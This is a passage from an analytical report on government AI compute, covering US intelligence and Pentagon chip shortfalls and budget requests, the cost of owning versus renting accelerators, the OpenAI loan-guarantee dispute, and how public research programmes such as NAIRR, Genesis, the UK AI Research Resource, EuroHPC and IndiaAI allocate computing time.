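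Venado also shows how quickly such an advantage fades. Los Alamos announced the arrival of OpenAI's models in August 2025, and by May 2026 Lehane was calling o3 "then-frontier". The machine uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, the generation before the Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT require. Los Alamos may therefore need new hardware to repeat what it did with o3. Keeping compute "refreshable" is likely to cost more over time than the other qualities on Lehane's list.

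### The shortage at the NSA and the CIA

By May 2026 the intelligence agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Officials told The New York Times that the agencies had budgeted too little in earlier years for facilities that could house current chips. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, where Grace Blackwell chips were scarce. Each of these chips combines an ordinary processor with two accelerators. They need liquid cooling and a lot of power, so operators cannot simply install them in older buildings.

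Officials worried that the agencies were falling behind in testing and deploying AI for top-secret work. Language models help agencies sift huge volumes of intelligence and are particularly good at finding intercepted messages that human analysts have overlooked. An agency with older models might miss a message that a newer model would have found, though the officials gave no public example of this. The shortage became more pressing in the spring, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model reportedly so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that at first only a few agencies, banks and other firms received it.

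The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and supporting infrastructure. Congress still had to approve that money, but the administration moved $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner. If each accelerator costs $75,000, including its share of the server and network, $9 billion would buy 120,000 Blackwell accelerators. That is equivalent to roughly 270,000 H100s, or less than a fifth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The true number would be lower because the money must also cover secure buildings, power and cooling. On the same basis, the $800 million would buy about 10,000 accelerators.

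Outsiders can't easily tell whether Congress has funded the $9 billion request, because intelligence budgets are secret. In June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in emergency spending, mostly for defence and the Iran war. Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress with $67B for defense* (2026) lists $12.1 billion for classified programmes and $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that only about $1 billion of the classified sum relates to the war. The rest is large enough to include the $9 billion, but the White House request gives no details.

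The agencies' annual funding was also unsettled this autumn. Fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October, but the bill funding defence and intelligence for that year was still a committee draft in mid-November, according to the date on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026).

### The Pentagon's $46 billion request

Congress has not created a national compute reserve of the kind Altman described. The nearest equivalent is the Pentagon's request in April, a month before Lehane's letter, for $46 billion of "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview*, 2026). That is about a third more than the capital in Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the world's largest AI site by power.

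The Pentagon says it has been buying small clusters of GPUs piecemeal, which it calls inefficient and unsustainable. It wants a shared system with a central core for training models, regional centres beside military commands in the United States and abroad, and accelerators in containers that troops can take into the field. The government would own most of this, and contractors would own and run some of it. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal initiative, which is probably the largest part of the total. It would build several hardened data centres approved for the most secret intelligence and fill them with a first fleet of GPUs. A separate $4.2 billion would go to procurement for a programme that had no funding in the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B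 request*.

All $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the Pentagon hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending with a simple majority. Lackey (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that senior Republicans on the committees that write spending bills have said another reconciliation bill is not an option. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own defence bill in June, and MeriTalk reported that the fight over the $350 billion was still to come.

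Senators have moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the annual bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That includes $9.4 billion for missile defence, $5.7 billion for fighter jets and, apparently, the $40.6 billion for new munitions contracts. About $13 billion is left for everything else in the package. Even if all of it went to AI infrastructure, the Pentagon would get less than a third of what it asked for.

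The senators also object to one-time money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the department had committed only half the funds from the previous reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. Such money also gets no automatic extension when Congress misses its deadline and continues the previous year's spending. The senators were writing about munitions, drones and ships, but their objection applies even more to accelerators. If two thirds of the $46 billion went on chips and servers that last five years, replacing them would cost about $6 billion a year, before any expansion.

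Money for hardware would also do little without money for the software that runs on it. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two presidential directives in June ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster, and that one of them also ordered agencies to protect leading models and data centres from foreign adversaries. But military commands buy most AI software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war has drained those accounts. Lackey, whose employer sells planning software to the military and so has an interest in the matter, points out that the emergency request contains no dedicated money for AI software.

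### Owning or renting

Cloud companies are expanding their own classified capacity. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud last year, more than the Pentagon's entire request. Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, reports that Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits this June. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, and the defence contractor Leidos announced in July that they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres approved for secret intelligence. An agency could therefore get dedicated, secure capacity without owning a data centre.

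The cost case for ownership is stronger for daily intelligence work than for emergencies. Renting an H100 for constant use costs about $24,000 a year at October's prices. Owning one costs about $10,000 a year, plus roughly $500 for electricity and the cost of staff. Renting would become cheaper if rents fell below about $1.20 an hour, which is less than the lowest price in October. These are commercial prices, and classified sites cost more to build and run whoever owns them. But an agency that is sure it can keep its accelerators busy has good reason to buy while rents are this high. The saving disappears if the machines are idle half the time or if the agency cannot hire people to run them. Engineers with security clearances are scarce, and a cloud company can spread their salaries over many customers.

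Owning compute also protects an agency from a supplier that fails to deliver, but it gives the agency little control over the models. A developer can still refuse to license its model or limit what the government does with it, which was the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic this year. In May the NSA was finishing a classified contract for Anthropic's models that would bar their use on Americans' data. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so owning chips would not have given the agency the right to run ChatGPT on them.

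France's armed forces ministry opened its own classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, near Paris in September 2025, and keeps it off the internet. The same month, Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure cloud of its own. France has more direct control but must pay to replace Asgard's chips. Britain can have Google upgrade the hardware but depends on an American company for a service it might need in a dispute with the United States.

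Military owners also face the constraints that private builders face. A base still needs a grid connection. Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that in June the House committee added to its defence bill a requirement to scrutinise data centres proposed on military installations.

### The backstop dispute

Critics suspect that a national reserve would be a way to subsidise AI companies, partly because of how Altman came to propose it. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee could lower the cost of financing chips and let companies borrow more against them. Asked whether this meant a federal "backstop for chip investment", Friar answered "Exactly." That evening she withdrew the word "backstop" and said OpenAI was not seeking one for its commitments, according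 to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman posted about the reserve the next day.

Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips. Without a guarantee, lenders might offer $7 billion. With one, they might offer $9 billion at a lower interest rate. If the company fails before repaying anything and the chips resell for $4 billion, the loss is divided as follows.

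| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own money | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Loan | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| Loss to the company's owners | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss to lenders | $3 billion | None |
| Loss to taxpayers | None | $5 billion |

The total loss is $6 billion either way, but the guarantee moves most of it to the public. If the company succeeds, its owners keep the profit and the government gets nothing unless it charged a fee.

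In a post, Altman denied wanting guarantees for OpenAI's data centres and said taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout. But on 27 October, ten days before the post, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. It had also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand American production of transformers and other grid equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) points out that such support could indirectly benefit data-centre builders. Altman replied that the proposals were meant for the whole industry, but The Decoder argued that a company as dominant as OpenAI would still gain the most.

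On 28 January Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Altman to ask what public support OpenAI had sought and whether it would share any resulting gains with taxpayers. She asked for answers by 13 February. Warren supports tax credits and loan guarantees for critical industries, but not when the public bears the risk while executives and investors keep the gains. The letter is mainly about loans and tax credits and does not examine the case for a reserve.

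Warren estimates that OpenAI's revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of the $1.4 trillion it has committed to spend over eight years. The estimate uses OpenAI's projections of $100 billion in revenue in 2028 and $200 billion a year by 2030, and generously applies the larger figure to every year from 2029 to 2033. It leaves out the $90 billion that the company expected for 2026 and 2027, which would cut the gap to about $210 billion. But it assumes that OpenAI can spend all its revenue on these commitments, though the company also has to pay staff and other costs. The gap could easily be larger than $300 billion, and investors may not fill it.

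### Would a reserve subsidise AI companies?

If the government buys $10 billion of chips at the market price, it can use them, and its loss is limited to the value they lose during that time. Unlike under a guarantee, it doesn't have to pay if a company fails. Altman's distinction between a government-owned reserve and a guarantee is sound, but it weakens if the government rents. A developer can borrow against a ten-year government contract, and a bank will treat that contract almost as a guarantee if the government cannot cancel it.

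CoreWeave is one of OpenAI's main data-centre partners. Warren describes it as heavily in debt, and says it took on much of that debt to fulfil its contract with OpenAI. Warren also cites a report that OpenAI's partners have borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for the company. When an intelligence agency rents from CoreWeave, part of its money helps to service CoreWeave's debts. This is normal when buying from an indebted company, and it need not be a bad deal. But if CoreWeave came close to failing, officials would have a security reason to rescue it, and its lenders would know that.

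Government purchases could also support the industry if private investment fell, but the amounts so far are too small to support the whole market. If the world's yearly spending of nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres halved, the Pentagon's $46 billion would replace about a tenth of the loss, even if the department spent it all in one year. Buying in a slump could be a good deal for taxpayers because chips would be cheap. It would become a bailout if the government paid more than the market price or bought machines that no agency had requested before prices fell.

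Today the market is tight, so the opposite worry applies. When the government buys accelerators that are in short supply, other buyers get fewer and pay more. A rough estimate is:

rise in price ≈ share of supply the government takes ÷ (response of private demand + response of supply)

The world is adding the equivalent of about 30 million H100s this year, so the intelligence agencies' 270,000 would be about 0.9% of new supply, and the Pentagon's $46 billion would buy nearly 5%. Suppose private buyers cut their orders by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, and chipmakers cannot make any more. The intelligence purchase would then raise prices by nearly 2%, and the Pentagon's by more than 9%. If chipmakers could also raise output by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, these increases would halve. H100 rental prices rose by 40% early this year, so private demand affects prices far more, but universities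 and small companies would feel even a 9% rise. Spreading the orders over several years would reduce the increase.

Lehane's letter also promotes two OpenAI security programmes, and the company would benefit if agencies had more hardware to run its models. There is separate evidence of the shortage, since officials described it to reporters independently and the Pentagon had asked for its $46 billion before Lehane wrote. But OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to doubt its view of how much compute the government needs and which chips it should buy. ChatGPT's newest versions need Grace Blackwell chips, while Anthropic's Mythos can also run, less efficiently, on the previous generation. An agency willing to use Mythos would therefore have had a smaller shortage than one that insisted on ChatGPT.

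The government could limit a seller's influence by buying chips and models separately. Before ordering hardware, an agency could test several developers' models on the same analytical tasks and record how many accelerator-hours each needs. It could then choose machines that run more than one of the models well, so that it could switch developers without rebuilding its data centres.

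## How do public research programmes share out compute?

A public research programme has thousands of possible users and too few GPU-hours for all of them, so its managers need a way to choose. Some programmes ask scientists to review each other's proposals, and some reserve time for work that ministers consider important. Others hand out vouchers to spend with commercial clouds, or let eligible users rent accelerators at a subsidised price. The method affects who gets access, how long they wait and how much of the public money goes to chip and cloud companies.

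### The US National AI Research Resource

A 2020 law set up a task force to design the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing for American researchers. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) delivered its plan after 18 months. According to FedScoop, it called for $750 million every two years to keep the machines and other resources up to date, and $55 million to $65 million a year to run the programme. Over six years that comes to about $2.6 billion, the amount the task force asked Congress to commit, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

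Congress did not provide the money the task force asked for. In January 2024 the NSF instead launched a two-year pilot, using money agencies already had and contributions from companies. Davies and Vipra put the federal share at $30 million and the private share at $80 million. The total is about an eighth of what the task force wanted for two years.

The pilot is also smaller than the usual estimate suggests. Nagar and Eaves put its capacity at 5,000 H100s in 2025. *The NAIRR Pilot*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives a matching figure for the machines available in April 2024. One machine, Summit, supplied 87.5% of that capacity, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to retire it in October 2024. The other machines together were equivalent to only about 600 H100s.

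NSF-funded centres have since added newer hardware. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the machines open to applicants in January. They include 1,360 H100-class chips, 608 of them in Vista, a system at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and about 2,100 older Nvidia chips, equivalent to perhaps another 400 H100s. NAIRR can therefore draw on roughly 1,800 H100-equivalents, excluding donated cloud time and a few experimental machines. This is about one eight-hundredth of Colossus 2. NAIRR's actual share is smaller, because most of these machines also serve scientists outside the programme.

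### How a NAIRR application works

A researcher applies with a proposal of no more than three pages, which must state the scientific goal, the software and data, the number of GPU-hours and the calculation behind that number. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to run a small test first and scale up from the result, and they list grant-style writing among the common mistakes. The work must involve AI, everyone who uses the machines must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, and the results must be public. Access is free, and the researcher has 12 months to use the GPU-hours.

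At least two reviewers read each proposal. They judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the experience to run it and whether the project needs NAIRR. A committee then matches approved projects to machines, and it can cut a request or move it to a different system. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if a request arrives by the 15th of a month, managers usually decide it by the end of the next month. Setting up access takes another one to three weeks.

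People who are not ready to write a full request have two shorter routes. A start-up project gives a team up to three months on one machine, and reviewers decide within two weeks. Teachers can apply for a whole class. Dahan and colleagues give teachers the example of 150 students who each use a large GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, a total of 3,000 GPU-hours.

The average research team gets little compute by industry standards. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, reports that about 900 teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years, or about 360 a year. If those 360 had the 1,360 newest accelerators to themselves, each would get about 33,000 GPU-hours a year, equivalent to fewer than four accelerators running continuously. Renting that much would cost about $90,000 at October's price of $2.74 an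 hour. This much compute is enough for a university group to do good work, such as adapting an existing model to medical images, but not to train a large model from scratch.

Managers could give bigger shares to fewer projects. The same 1,360 accelerators could support four projects with 340 each for a year. Oak Ridge took this approach with Summit, where projects had to be big enough to use at least a fifth of the machine. NAIRR's other managers have mostly spread the time widely, in keeping with the programme's aim of equal access for small colleges and large universities.

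### From pilot to permanent programme

According to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, the NAIRR pilot was meant to end in January 2026, but the NSF kept it running. On 1 September the agency awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with its counterpart in Texas. The center's staff will build a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply the machines. The NSF says more than 25 private partners have taken part so far.

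The money pays for staff and coordination, and the centre may not spend it on research or hardware (GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). At $7 million a year, it is about an eighth of the task force's operating budget. This fits the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which called for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR operation with more computing from technology companies. The NSF is spending a further $100 million on regional hubs, whose members are also expected to provide the compute. The agency will make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million for coordination and training, according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by a company that sells grant-writing software.

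No law yet establishes NAIRR. Under the CREATE AI Act, a committee within the White House science office would oversee it and an NSF office would run it, using computing donated by federal agencies and companies (ExecutiveGov (2025)). The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, on 25 June according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). A Senate version from April would give the NSF a year to set up the programme (BillTrack50's *CREATE AI Act* (2026)). By early September neither chamber had voted on the Act. Until one of the bills passes, the NSF can shrink or close NAIRR whenever its budget tightens. Even if one does pass, Congress would still have to fund the machines.

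### The Genesis Mission and donated compute

Much more money is going to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The Energy Department leads it and is building a national platform that connects AI models to its laboratories' supercomputers. The work includes modelling the power grid, detecting biological threats early and designing weapons. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the White House announced federal commitments of more than $5 billion in July. That is over 140 times the award for NAIRR's operations centre.

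In Genesis, unlike NAIRR, the government sets the problems and teams compete for money to work on them. The department's first call offered $293 million and led to 278 awards, averaging about $1 million each. Large teams had to include a private partner, and more companies than universities or national laboratories took part in the winning teams, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. A linguist studying rare languages could ask NAIRR for computing time but would struggle to fit a Genesis call.

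On 8 October the White House announced that 11 companies would give $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to a consortium of companies, universities and laboratories that supports the mission. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The $2.4 billion total is close to what the NAIRR task force wanted from Congress over six years.

The face value of such a pledge is a poor guide to how much computing it will provide. $2.4 billion would buy a year's use of 100,000 H100s at October's transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, but only 46,000 at the $5.97 that Amazon charges for its Capacity Blocks. Part of the pledge is software, which costs a company almost nothing to copy, so the number of accelerators will be smaller still. A government that wants to know what it has received should ask the donor to state the donation in GPU-hours, with the type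 of chip and the dates.

Donors also keep a lot of control over what they give, as NAIRR's rules show. Every supplier has a seat on the committee that matches projects to machines, so a company can influence which work runs on its hardware. Companies can also stop giving. In January, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", while those from IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, were open. Some companies offer "deep partnerships", in which they work closely with selected teams and set the topics and deadlines. Researchers who request only government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the private partners.

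Voltage Park's gift is easier to value than most because the company stated it in hours. It promised a million hours of H100 time (Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025)), worth about $2.7 million at October's price and enough to keep 114 accelerators busy for a year. Microsoft's $40 million of credits for Genesis researchers, spread over three years, work only on its Azure cloud. The Energy Department chooses the research projects, but a team that spends three years building its software on Azure may find it expensive to leave when the credits run out. Wilkinson gives the sums in October's pledge but not the terms, so it is unclear whether the companies could withdraw credits or veto projects, as they can in effect under NAIRR.

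### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource has a clearer budget, with over £1 billion for a twentyfold expansion from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" (quintillions of calculations per second) in 2025 to 420 by 2030, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). These figures can't be compared directly with the 3.77 exaFLOPS that CSET counted for NAIRR, because CSET counted more precise calculations, of which a chip can do fewer per second. The British figures appear to use the low-precision speed that Nvidia advertises, about 4 petaFLOPS for an H100. On that basis Britain had about 5,300 H100-equivalents in 2025 and will have about 106,000 in 2030.

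The plan works out at about £10,000 per H100-equivalent added, far below today's price of an H100, so it relies on chips of the same computing power getting cheaper. That is a reasonable assumption, but other buyers will benefit from lower prices too. If world capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in the same five years, and Britain's public share would fall by four fifths despite the expansion. The whole resource would need roughly 74 megawatts at today's efficiency, compared with the 6 gigawatts of AI data centres the department expects Britain to need by 2030.

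The department has changed the way it allocates time. It says managers used to care more about keeping machines full than about what the work achieved. The new system has three tracks:

- General use covers short projects by universities, public bodies and companies, through a quick application.
- Mission research covers longer projects in fields the government has chosen, such as fusion and medical research, through calls with set themes.
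- Two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, have guaranteed capacity, which they allocate themselves.

One of the programme's principles is "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone may apply, but managers will give large amounts of compute to a few ambitious projects rather than a little to everyone. Another lets managers redirect capacity quickly in a crisis. The Security Institute, which tests AI models for dangers, has a guaranteed share, so it does not have to compete with chemists or start-ups for the machines.

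British researchers have reason to doubt long-term promises. An earlier government planned an exascale supercomputer costing about £900 million, and its successor paused the project. The roadmap commits up to £750 million to a new machine at Edinburgh, due in 2027. In July 2025 the department warned that most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

The European Union shares supercomputers between countries through a partnership called EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, half from the EU and half from its member states. Davies and Vipra report that half of the computing time is open to researchers across the EU, while the member states decide who gets the rest. Access is free, and companies may apply if they publish their results. Pooling lets a Portuguese laboratory use a Finnish supercomputer that Portugal would not have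 built alone, but each machine needs agreement among several governments.

The EU has added "AI factories", supercomputing centres that also offer data, training and help to start-ups. Nagar and Eaves describe plans for nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to support up to five much larger "gigafactories", which public bodies and companies would build together, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. If those chips were H100s, one gigafactory would have almost as much compute as Britain plans for its entire AI Research Resource in 2030, and if they were newer, it would have more.

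### India, Canada, China and California

Under the IndiaAI Mission, India pays private cloud companies to rent accelerators to approved researchers, students and start-ups at a subsidised rate. The companies bid to supply the chips. In late 2025 the government reported more than 38,000 accelerators at an average of about 65 rupees ($0.70) an hour, with a subsidy of up to 40%. At the full subsidy, the companies would receive about 108 rupees ($1.15) an hour. This unsubsidised price is less than half of October's transaction price for an H100, although the Indian average includes weaker chips. Competitive bidding may therefore have lowered prices for users as much as the subsidy did.

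The scheme spares the government the cost of building public data centres and the need to replace ageing chips, but the government must still decide whom to approve. People who worked on India's scheme told Davies and Vipra that they found it hard to define eligibility and share the resources fairly. Start-ups also need some cash, which a free programme would not require.

In Canada, academics apply for time on national machines through a yearly competition run by the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. In last month's budget, the government promised a larger scheme for companies, with 500 megawatts of "sovereign" AI compute paid for mostly with private capital. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) puts the country's current AI data centre capacity at about 300 megawatts. At 0.7 kilowatts each, 500 megawatts would run about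 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times Britain's target for 2030.

Data centre developers need large, reliable customers before banks will lend to them, and with demand so high they prefer established foreign companies to Canadian start-ups. Canada's government would therefore pool start-ups and guarantee that the computing they order is paid for. It does not plan to own the computing capacity, and it has not yet settled the details of the scheme.

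Such a guarantee costs the government little when compute is scarce, because another customer will take over a failed start-up's contract. It costs much more in a slump, when more start-ups fail. Suppose the government guarantees contracts for 10,000 accelerators at $2.74 an hour, all the customers go bankrupt, and the market rent has dropped to $1.50. The government would lose $1.24 per accelerator-hour, or about $109 million a year. Pooling start-ups would reduce the risk from one bad company, but not the risk that all of them struggle together.

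China treats computing more like a utility. Since 2021 its National Integrated Computing Power Network has linked data centres and supercomputers so that researchers and companies can buy time on distant machines. The government has named eight regional hubs and placed many of the data centres in western provinces with cheap clean energy. City governments have opened more than 30 centres with GPU clusters. Several cities, including Shanghai, issue compute vouchers that pay part of a start-up's bill at an approved data centre.

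American export controls restrict sales of the best AI chips to China, which limits what China's network can offer. Davies and Vipra find that the controls hurt start-ups more than large firms, which can stockpile chips. Vouchers help start-ups pay for computing time, but they can't provide access to better machines that are full or that China cannot buy.

California has not yet built CalCompute, its proposed public cluster. Nagar and Eaves point out that the state's bill, SB 53, set up a commission to study the cluster but did not settle its size or cost. The governor signed the bill in September 2025, and the resulting plan is due by 1 January 2027. New York is further along, as its leading universities share a cluster through a consortium called Empire AI.

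| Programme | Who owns the machines | Capacity | Price to users | Who may apply | How time is allocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: NAIRR | Universities and public laboratories, plus donor companies | About 1,800 H100-equivalents before donations | Free | Researchers and teachers at US institutions | Monthly peer review |
| UK: AI Research Resource | Publicly funded centres, with rented cloud to come | About 5,300 H100-equivalents in 2025; 106,000 planned for 2030 | Free | Universities, public bodies and companies | Reviewed proposals, themed calls and guaranteed shares |
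| EU: EuroHPC and AI factories | EU and member states | Nine new supercomputers planned, tripling AI capacity | Free if results are public | Researchers, public bodies and companies | Reviewed proposals; states control half of the time |
| India: IndiaAI | Cloud companies | Over 38,000 accelerators in 2025 | About $0.70 an hour on average | Researchers, students and start-ups | Subsidised rental |
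| Canada: 2026 pledge | Private developers | 500 megawatts, roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents | Commercial rates | Canadian AI companies | Contracts with a government guarantee |
| China: national network | Cities, state laboratories and companies | Over 30 city centres, besides other sites | Paid, with vouchers in some cities | Universities and companies | Rental and vouchers |
| California: CalCompute | Undecided | None yet | Undecided | Researchers and start-ups | Undecided |

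The capacities are hard to compare because India's 38,000 accelerators include several types of chip, and Canada's figure is a promised amount of electrical power. The NAIRR and British figures are totals for machines with different networks, so no single project could use all the machines at once.

### Demand, waiting times and results

Researchers want more computing time than these programmes have. In Britain the public systems are "routinely oversubscribed", and the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reports that some researchers look elsewhere while others plan smaller projects. The second group does not appear on any waiting list, because people who expect a refusal do not apply. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications for large allocations in 2025, up from 366 in 2016, although the number fell by 37 in 2024. These counts leave out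 the size of each request, so demand for GPU-hours could have grown much faster than the number of applications.

A team applying to NAIRR can wait up to three months for a decision and a few more weeks for access. This is bearable for a year-long project but awkward for a student who needs results before a spring deadline. Buying compute commercially is not always faster. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab said last month of the Canadian market that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." In a shortage like that, a three-month wait for free compute may be better than trying to buy it.

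There is little evidence on results. The NSF reports that the NAIRR pilot supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of students, in all 50 states. These figures show that the programme reached beyond a few famous universities, but not what researchers discovered with the compute or what they would have done without it. Some would have used grant money to rent cloud machines, and others would have given up.

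A public programme could cheaply test whether its compute helps researchers. Reviewers already rank or score proposals, so a funder could wait two years and then compare the papers, software and later grants of applicants who only just won with those of applicants who only just missed. The two groups should be very similar, so if the winners did much better, the programme would have good evidence that compute made the difference. NAIRR could also publish the requests it cut, with the amounts sought and granted, which would show how large the shortage is.

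Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 officials and experts about public compute in several countries. Interviewees said that governments often reach different people from those they hope to reach, and that established users, who know how to write the applications and run the machines, can end up with most of the computing time. They also said that many researchers and start-ups want only a small cluster, a working software environment and someone to call when a job fails. The company Granted, which sells help with applications and so has some interest in this view, similarly argues that the lack of a clear entry point and a support desk held NAIRR back more than the number of GPUs did. The interviews support part of this argument, but they do not explain the oversubscription in Britain, where machines are full.

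Shortages of people may also limit what the programmes achieve, because a laboratory that cannot afford a student has nobody to use its free GPU-hours. Granted points out that the NSF cut its planned graduate fellowships for 2027 from nearly 2,600 to 1,500 while it was expanding NAIRR.

### The largest public and private machines

The gap between public and private machines is widening. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that in early 2025 the largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing power of the largest private one, the first Colossus. El Capitan was equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, and Colossus 2 now has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 34 times as many. A training run that took Colossus 2 one day would take El Capitan more than a month if both machines ran it equally efficiently.

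El Capitan is closed to most scientists because it is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Vista, the largest H100-class system on NAIRR's January list, has 608 accelerators, and Colossus 2 has about 2,500 times its computing power. Together, NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips can supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year, which Colossus 2 could supply in eight hours.

A single project could still do serious work on public machines. CSET calculated that the GPU time NAIRR had allocated by mid-2024 would have been enough to train a model like GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, but not one like GPT-4. Nobody could have used the time that way, because it was spread across many projects and machines. Companies have since trained models with far more compute, so public programmes have fallen further behind what the most advanced models require.

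### Are the programmes too small?

Nagar and Eaves argue that nearly all the American programmes are too small for the country's universities, let alone for non-profit groups and other public bodies. They want the government to move from pilots to a national build-out. NAIRR's size supports their argument, since their estimate of it was several times too high by the time they published it.

The right size depends on what the programme is meant to do. To let academics train models that rival those of the leading companies, the government would need something like a gigafactory and would have to replace it every few years. To let 10,000 groups a year test and adapt existing models, it could give each group 5,000 GPU-hours, which would take about 5,700 H100s running continuously. These would cost around $57 million a year before power and staff, based on earlier estimates of $10,000 a year per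 accelerator. This would be three times NAIRR's present capacity, but the cost is well within the $375 million a year that the task force proposed to spend on resources. Much of the gap between NAIRR and industry therefore does not matter to most NAIRR users, although a small group of academics who study how large models behave do need large machines.

A larger programme would also have to serve those two groups differently. Monthly peer review suits the 10,000 small projects poorly, because reviewers would have to read 830 proposals a month for fairly small awards. An automatic allowance for small requests would free reviewers to look carefully at the few large ones. NAIRR's start-up projects are a step in that direction.

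### Do chip and cloud companies gain most?

In a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body focused on AI's effects on society, Davies and Vipra worry that government vouchers for commercial clouds may subsidise the companies that already dominate. They add that a government building its own AI clusters buys the chips from the same few suppliers. An order written specifically for AI hardware also leaves fewer possible sellers, which weakens the government's bargaining position.

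A simple example shows how vouchers can enrich suppliers. Suppose a country has 100,000 accelerators, all rented at $2.74 an hour, and nobody can add more this year. The government gives start-ups that use 1,000 of them a 40% discount, which costs it about $1,100 an hour. The start-ups try to rent more, and because the number of machines is fixed, the price rises until someone else drops out. If all customers respond to price in the same way, the rise is:

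rise in price = voucher users' share of the market × discount = 1% × 40% = 0.4%

The price rises by about 1.1 cents per accelerator-hour, so the start-ups keep nearly all of their discount. But the cloud companies collect the extra 1.1 cents on all 100,000 accelerators, which comes to about $1,100 an hour, as much as the government spends. In effect, other customers pay for the start-ups' gain, and the public money goes to the cloud companies. If the companies could add capacity as readily as customers cut back, the price would rise half as much, and half of the subsidy would pay for extra computing.

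The government can limit this by paying for capacity that would not otherwise exist. India's bidding process and Canada's guarantee both aim to bring in new supply, though in a shortage, chips that go to India or Canada are unavailable to other buyers. Davies and Vipra recommend attaching conditions to the support. Most programmes already require users to publish their results. Few ask for a share of profits or ownership when a company benefits, partly because most users do basic research and have no profits to share. Asking for such a share would make more sense for Canada's start-ups than for NAIRR's university teams.

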